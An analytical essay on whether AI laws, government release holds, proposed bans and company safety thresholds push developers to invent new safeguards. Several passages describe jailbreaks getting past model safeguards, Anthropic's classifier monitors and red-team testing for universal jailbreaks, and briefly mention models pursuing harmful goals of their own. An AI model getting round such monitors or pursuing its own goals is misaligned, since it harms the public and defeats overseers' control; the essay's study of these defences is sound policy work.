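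Some of the best evidence that mandatory planning works comes from factories. In the 1990s, fourteen American states required manufacturers to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing pollution, but did not prescribe a method or a level of emissions. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tracked about 31,000 plants across the country and compared changes at plants covered by these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. Toxic releases fell by nearly 30 percent more at the covered plants, which were also more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect seemed to last about six years.

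Comparing changes rather than levels removes any lasting differences between states, such as one being cleaner than another. But the states chose to adopt these laws, and may have done so when their industries were already under pressure to improve. The plants also reported their own releases. Even so, a reduction of that size is impressive for a rule that required only planning.

The study measured pollution, not invention. A plant that has never examined its use of solvents can often save money by wasting less or by buying a substitute already on sale. If planning mainly uncovers cheap improvements like these, the benefit should fade as plants run out of them, which fits the six-year pattern. AI developers may also have neglected cheap safeguards, and a compulsory review could lead them to use them. But they would lack the public measure of results that the plants had. Each plant already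 had to publish the pounds of toxic chemicals it released, so managers, neighbours and Bennear could see whether the plan had worked.

Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) after vetoing the stricter bill, and SB 53 draws on it. The report treats the science of evaluating AI as still immature and recommends policies that generate evidence for later decisions. On this view, a process rule can be a first stage, because a regulator that has read several years of risk assessments and incident reports is better placed to set a limit than one that starts from nothing. The report also supports drawing on developers' expertise, provided that someone independent can verify safety claims.

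The state laws provide for some of this learning. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. New York's new office must suggest changes to the law itself in a yearly report starting in 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same starting in 2029. But both states exempt the original incident reports from their public records laws, and what they publish must be anonymous and aggregated. This protects secrets but makes it harder for outside researchers to learn which safeguard failed.

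Experts generally approve of such measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 of them about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62 to 87 percent agreed that outside audits before release would be. The survey collected opinions about reducing risk before any of the state laws passed, and it did not test whether the measures work.

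### Could these laws spread or reward a new technique?

Publication can spread a safeguard that already exists. When one developer describes how it handles a risk, its rivals can copy the idea, and all three states ask developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". But developers are allowed to redact trade secrets. Redacting the details of a technique slows its spread but preserves the incentive to invent it, which is weaker when rivals can copy the technique without developing it themselves.

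The European phrase "state of the art" is stronger. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So if one company shows that a better safeguard works, others may have to match it. This could create a market for outside suppliers of safeguards, as the exhaust limits did for catalyst firms.

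The clause can't force anyone to invent a technique, though, because the state of the art is by definition what someone has already achieved. If no developer improves its safeguards, the requirement doesn't change. A developer that does improve them raises the minimum that it must meet, as under rules tied to the best available equipment.

These laws are more likely to encourage new tests. The AI Act applies its state-of-the-art standard directly to evaluation, and the Illinois law will give auditors paying customers every year. ARI says there is not yet a healthy market for independent verification of AI companies. A legal requirement could help create one, much as the settlement with truck engine makers paid for early work on portable emissions equipment. But an auditor who checks only compliance can do much of the job by reading documents and interviewing staff, so demand for new ways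 to test models may be modest.

There is little sign so far that any of these laws has produced a new safeguard. When the EU finished its Code, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would make companies' practices safer, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that it set a minimum far beyond what the industry was doing. If CSET was right, the Code could have changed what companies do, but both assessed the text before there were results to measure.

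The American laws required fewer new practices. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and New York's legislature made the same finding. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. For the leading companies, the main change is that an attorney general can now hold them to what they publish. Smaller or more secretive developers may have to do more to catch up, which would be diffusion in Schumpeter's sense.

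It is also early to judge these laws. The Illinois audits start in 2028, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California is due to publish its first yearly summary of incidents in January 2027, but the law does not require the summary to cover which safeguards developers used or whether any were new.

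## AI bans, release holds and limits on model size

The state and European laws mostly let developers decide whether to release a model. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. These holds, a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, and proposals to limit how fast models grow are the closest AI equivalents to the supersonic speed ban. Whether they encourage research on safeguards depends largely on whether a developer can find out what would satisfy the government.

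### What the government asked for in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June the government used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern.

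The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak.

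Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government had some reason to act before it was sure, because the jailbreak might have turned out to unlock much more. But Anthropic could not have predicted from any published rule that this finding would take its product off the market.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the normal way to release models.

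Legally, this was only a request. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a framework for vetting models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences. But the Commerce Department had just forced a product made by one of OpenAI's rivals off the market. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the two actions together a de facto licensing scheme, which is a fair description.

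### How the holds ended

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the hold | Binding order | Request |
| Duration | 12 to 30 June | Limited release from 26 June, public release on 9 July |
| Reason | None specified in the order; later, one jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Known change in safeguards | A new classifier | None reported |

A classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon jailbreak got only requests of this kind past them. During the hold, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also flags innocent coding requests more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder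 to use for defending networks.

The order therefore produced a better safeguard in 18 days, and Anthropic paid for it. But the safeguard improved on a technique the company already used, much as carmakers responded to California's first exhaust limit by adjusting their existing engines. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, when there was no hold.

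The new classifier may not have made the public much safer, because weaker models could do what it blocked. It is also unclear what test the classifier passed. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which would mean the old safeguards had not clearly failed.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which might help more in the long run. Under the draft, severity depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, a government could announce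 in advance what score would lead it to stop a release.

OpenAI had done most of its known safety work before its limited release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes an automated search for jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the hold, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The hold gave officials time to examine the model, but there is no sign that it led to a new safeguard.

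Short holds also cost developers little. If a model earns 1,000 a year, an 18-day hold costs its developer about 49, so a research project that costs 100 would not pay for itself by avoiding one such hold, even if it were certain to succeed. A developer that feared a hold of several months would have more reason to do the research, and in June neither company could be sure how long its hold would last.

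### Criteria that developers cannot see

Officials gave conflicting public accounts of whether the government was approving models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

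The executive order was supposed to make the process more regular. It directed three agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

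Some of this is worth keeping secret, because published test questions could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them, much as Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise the official emissions test. But a regulator can hide the test and still publish the pass mark. Carmakers know how much nitrogen oxide a diesel may emit on the road without knowing exactly what traffic and weather it will meet. Similarly, an AI developer could know, for example, that its model must withstand 1,000 hours of expert testing without a serious jailbreak, but not know what the testers will try.

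The government's next steps were mostly about process. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that leading AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by their boards. Hiring an auditor does not give developers a target, but the standards could if they specify results.

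### A prohibition with an exit condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders also proposed a ban, but senators did not expect his proposal or two other AI bills to move forward, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

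Unlike the FAA in 1973, the signatories name the conditions for lifting their ban. Research could help meet the scientific condition, but a government would still have to decide whose agreement counts and how much is enough, perhaps by asking a standing panel of experts for a verdict.

Evidence for the panel would be harder to produce than evidence about supersonic flight. Boom Supersonic could fly a test aircraft under a special authorisation and show that no audible boom reached the ground, but if the law forbids anyone to develop superintelligence, nobody can legally build a test version. Researchers would have to argue from weaker systems, which might behave differently, or from mathematical guarantees that would hold at any level of ability. A narrow exemption for closely supervised experiments would make the condition easier to meet, but many supporters of the ban would see those experiments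 as the danger they want to prevent.

No safety technique can guarantee public support. People might accept that superintelligence is safe and still reject it because they fear for their jobs or do not want a few companies to have so much power. A government could at least make this condition measurable, for example by holding a referendum.

The earlier calculation can be applied to a ban that lifts only if both scientists and the public agree. Suppose a working safety technique has a 50 percent chance of convincing scientists and, if it does, the public has a 40 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that success lifts the ban, q, is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With the earlier figures, the expected return on research is 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40, well below its cost of 100. But superintelligence might be worth far more than an ordinary product. If it were worth 10,000 to its developer, the expected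 return would be 400, which is more than the research costs.

A ban on superintelligence would give each company a reason to wait for someone else to do the safety research. To convince other scientists, a company would probably have to show them how its technique worked, and once the ban ended, its rivals could build superintelligence too. Governments would therefore probably have to pay for much of this work, as NASA did for research on sonic booms.

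The signatories could reply that they want to prevent a catastrophe, and that the ban could do so even if nobody invented anything. They could also point out that the ban leaves other AI legal. The CFC phase-out encouraged research because companies could still sell refrigerators that used other chemicals. A ban on superintelligence might likewise shift investment to narrower systems, such as AI for designing drugs, whose developers would not have to wait for the ban to end.

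### Counting training operations

Any rule for frontier AI has to define which models or companies it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American states' figure of 10²⁶.

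The states use the 10²⁶ figure to decide who has to follow their rules, and they do not forbid anyone to go above it. If a government turned the figure into a cap, the cap would be a proxy limit, and better safeguards would not help a developer meet it.

A cap would instead encourage developers to invent ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, which they are already very good at. ARI warns that such gains may eventually let models trained with less compute match today's frontier models.

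*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10²⁶ operations could, after one year, train a model that would previously have needed 6 × 10²⁶, and after two years, one that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷. To keep capabilities from rising, the government would have to divide the cap by six every year. After three years, the cap would be below 10²⁴ operations and would cover many ordinary models.

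A cap would also be hard to enforce from outside. Developers often keep their training compute private, and outsiders cannot measure it by studying the finished model, so a regulator would need access to the developer's records.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Its main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem before answering, and it did better when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Compute used after training does not count towards that threshold, however much it improves the model's abilities.

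Even counting the operations is hard. In the example above, suppose the 9 × 10²⁵ operations cover only the initial training on text, and later training makes up 15 percent of the total. The total is then about 1.06 × 10²⁶, so the model exceeds the threshold only if both stages count under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a training run that crashes and restarts counts twice, whether the total should include operations used to generate artificial training data, and whether a new model counts as covered if it is built on a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. They expect some developers to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators to spend their time checking the operation counts.

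### The case for a first filter, and for covering companies instead

Compute still has advantages as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies from having to prove their models are harmless. ARI would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The group accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, and it wants the regulator to review the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

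A filter that is too broad makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, and one that is too narrow misses dangerous models. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a filter fixed at 10²⁶ will miss increasingly capable models. ARI's version has less of this problem than a test applied to each model separately, because one training run above the line covers the developer. But a company that never trains a model above the line isn't covered, however capable its models are.

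Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general, which are common in law. They propose deciding which companies to regulate by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research or computing. By their estimate, only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A rule that covered those firms would not have to change whenever a new training method appeared. It could also address dangers not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

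A small company could spend less than the threshold and still build a dangerous model, especially if training keeps getting cheaper. It might copy a published method or start from a model whose parameters someone else has released. Lawmakers could cover large companies automatically and add smaller ones when tests show that their models are dangerous. But the spending threshold and the tests only determine who must follow the rules, so neither gives anyone a reason to invent a safeguard.

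### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in what a developer would have to achieve before releasing a model.

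| Bill and power | Type of rule | Could a developer know in advance what would satisfy the government? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: evaluate models and block dangerous ones | Process rule with a power to ban | No, because there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act: approve each advanced model before release | Prohibition until approval | Only if the regulator publishes what earns approval |
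| SAFE AI Act: set safety standards | Outcome threshold, if the standards specify results | Yes, once the regulator has written them |
| SAFE AI Act: block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Power to ban | No, unless the regulator defines "unacceptable" |
| SAFE AI Act: limit the growth of capabilities or inputs | Proxy limit | Yes, but a better safeguard would not help |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to verify developers' safety practices. Developers would know which steps to take but could not be sure that their models would not be blocked. The power to block models could still encourage some research, since no developer wants to find out too late that its safeguards were too weak. It would work better if the regulator publicly explained each decision, so that other developers could learn what went wrong.

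Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would effectively formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Licensing can work like either a ban or an outcome threshold. If the regulator announces that it will approve any model whose safeguards withstand a set amount of expert attack, developers can invest in meeting that target. If it decides case by case, developers would be in roughly the same position as Anthropic on 12 June, except that they would hear the objection before customers start using the model.

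The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a technology-forcing rule. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside each company would test them even before the company used them internally. The draft's effect on invention would depend mainly on whether the regulator set standards beyond what any existing safeguard achieves or copied current practice, in which case most developers would already comply.

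Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The delay could help inventors, as the long schedule for phasing out CFCs did, but only if the regulator published the standards at the start. If it spent the 18 months writing them, developers would have neither protection from the danger nor a target to work towards. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so for the first 18 months the draft would work mostly as a power to ban models.

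The draft would also let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as compute, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would give safety researchers more time, which may be the limits' main value. But a company that used the time to invent an excellent safeguard would face the same limit as one that invented nothing. The regulator could change that by promising a looser limit to any developer whose safeguards passed a published test.

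Another part of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would reward better safeguards without anyone setting a pass mark. If a developer expects to pay 300 in damages over the life of a model, and a new safeguard would cut that to 100, the developer gains 200 from the safeguard even if the old one already met every standard. Liability works like an emissions tax in this respect, but it is weaker against the worst disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

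Developers have asked for clearer rules, though they may also want rules that are easy to meet. In June Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Four months later Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was.

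ARI's blueprint shows how Congress could make even an emergency power more predictable. Each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions for halting development or release. If a danger arose that no standard covered, senior officials could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government could still have halted Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to go to court to keep the model offline past 15 June. Anthropic's tests of weaker models would have been directly relevant in that case.

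## Company thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

The leading AI developers have promised that if a model becomes able to do something especially dangerous, they will hold it back until a strong enough safeguard is ready. No law yet requires developers to reach a level of safety beyond what existing safeguards achieve, but these promises come close to such a requirement. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. If no strong enough safeguard exists yet, the promise gives the company a reason to invent one. But the same company writes the promise, judges whether it has kept it, and can change the wording.

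### How a capability threshold works

A developer's safeguards are due when its own model reaches a capability threshold, not on a fixed date, so a company that improves its models faster has less time to prepare its safeguards.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

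| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a trigger | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level", for example in hacking |
| Safeguard | For weapons, filters, access controls and security at least as strong as in 2025 | Whatever will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Measures described in a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough |
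| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If the safeguard is not ready | Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and publishes its reasons; it promises to delay only in limited cases, such as when it is clearly ahead of rivals | No release, but OpenAI may adjust the requirement if a rival has released a similar model | No general release until the governance body approves the safety case |

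People inside the company make the decision in all three cases. If Anthropic defends a release by arguing that rivals' models already pose much of the risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to protect the company's mission, must also approve the risk report.

None of the three companies says how often a safeguard may fail, so their researchers know which danger to work on but not how much protection would be enough. Other developers' policies are often less strict about when to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and finds that eight include conditions for halting it.

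### The filter Anthropic built for ASL-3

ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, is the best test of whether such a threshold leads to invention. It had a deployment standard to stop users from misusing a model and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic had to apply both standards to any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

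In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for meeting the standard, and its history of the policy reproduces them (Anthropic, 2026). The company was developing four layers of protection against misuse: controls on who could use a model with fewer restrictions, classifiers that checked requests and answers immediately, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

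The classifiers were the main research problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. A language model used the list to generate many sample requests and answers, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

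Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours searching a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. None found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a less restrictive version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers. When Anthropic invited the public to attack this version in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

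The new version raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a two-stage system that needs less computing. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, monitors every exchange by reading signals inside the main model. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which Anthropic made from its small Haiku 4.5 model. The system refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and uses about a fortieth of the computing of a single-stage version of the same design. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions even half as fully as an unprotected model would.

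Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. Because the filter was ready in time, Anthropic did not have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model.

As ASL-3 approached, Anthropic improved its protection against misuse but lowered its requirement for protection against theft. On 14 May, eight days before the activation, it changed a footnote so that the security standard covered fewer of the insiders who might steal a model. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

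### Did the threshold lead to the research?

The order of events supports the view that Anthropic's threshold forced the invention of a better safety technique. Anthropic set the threshold in 2023, named classifiers as part of its plan to meet it in 2024 and published the working system in 2025. Existing training was not enough, since most attacks succeeded without the classifiers. Anthropic regards its policy as a successful "forcing function", meaning that it made teams do difficult work they might otherwise have put off. This is useful testimony, but Anthropic is assessing its own policy.

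Developers already used simpler filters on chatbots. As with the catalytic converter, the difficult part was making a known technology reliable enough for everyday use. Anthropic funded that work and its own researchers did it, whereas outside suppliers developed most of the converter.

Anthropic also had other reasons to build the filter. A terrorist attack planned with its model would have been a disaster for the company whether or not it had a policy. A reputation for safety also helps it recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, recalls that many candidates joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

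The threshold probably had more effect on when Anthropic finished the filter and how thoroughly the company tested it than on whether it worked on filters at all. Commercial motives explain the second system better. The first had already satisfied ASL-3, but it would add 23.7% to the cost of running a model. Even without a safety rule, a company would pay for research to reduce that cost and to avoid refusals, which users dislike.

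Anthropic's current policy promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". That commits the company not to go back to weaker protection, but doesn't require it to invent anything more.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, released in October 2026, to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the improvement.

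None of the European or American laws described earlier specifically requires developers to remove such material. Chinese officials could have privately asked Moonshot to remove it, but the case suggests that a company will sometimes make its product less capable without a published rule requiring it. Moonshot released the model's weights in November. Anyone running their own copy could have switched off a separate filter like Anthropic's, so Moonshot had a practical reason to change the model itself.

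### What the companies changed

In a July 2026 article, ARI accused all three leading developers of having "walked back or worked around" their safety commitments. The article gives no examples, but each company's revisions are public.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests models every six months instead of every three | Avoids rushed, lower-quality tests |
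| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk; may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similar model | Focuses on the risks that matter most |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Minor revision |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Redefines its critical capability levels | Identifies the threats that need the strictest measures |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do; adds risk reports and safety roadmaps | One company cannot control the overall risk |
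| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds "tracked" capability levels and a stricter security level | No press release |

Anthropic made the largest retreat when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic expects to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't unconditionally commit the company to the industry-wide measures. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

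The timing adds to the suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to show in detail how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Congress similarly postponed the car exhaust limits as their deadlines approached. In Anthropic's defence, it had started publishing reports on the risk of models pursuing harmful goals before it had to.

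The rewrite also had benefits. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and in some circumstances an outside expert must review it. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, considers it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would break in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

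OpenAI's record is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old rating for release counted only the risk left after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already have qualified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, finds the new version clearer and better on the dangers of misaligned models used inside the company. But it also says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not say how confident it must be in a safeguard.

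Google DeepMind's published revisions do not show a similar retreat. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, concludes that the latest version improves the framework overall but still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. ARI's charge is therefore correct about Anthropic, partly correct about OpenAI and unproven about Google. Google may have worked around its framework in practice, which a comparison of texts would not reveal.

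California's fines for breaking a published framework may also affect how much companies promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets SB 53 and the European Code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy. A company has good reason to keep its most ambitious promises out of the document it writes to comply with the law, and a state might not be able to enforce promises that appear only in the company's own policy.

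### Deadlines a company sets for itself

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a safety roadmap with target dates. One goal was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them through its "bug bounty". The company was moderately confident of success and called the task a research problem.

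Anthropic built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties the company had run between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

This goal had the main features of a technology-forcing rule: a measurable result, a date and a free choice of method. It also seems to have produced a new tool, which tests safeguards but does not block anything itself. The goal may not have been very stringent, because Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind when it set the date. Anthropic also judged its own result and would have faced no penalty for failing.

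Anthropic also set a much weaker goal, promising to launch ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security. The goal required only a process, which a company can carry out without discovering anything. Anthropic had launched the projects by April, and then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be crossed if Anthropic observed or expected a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation was plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

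Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain.

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic's next report, in August, estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

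Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the decision was close. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet reached the threshold in July.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

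On 10 November, five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmarks show it. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from competitors.

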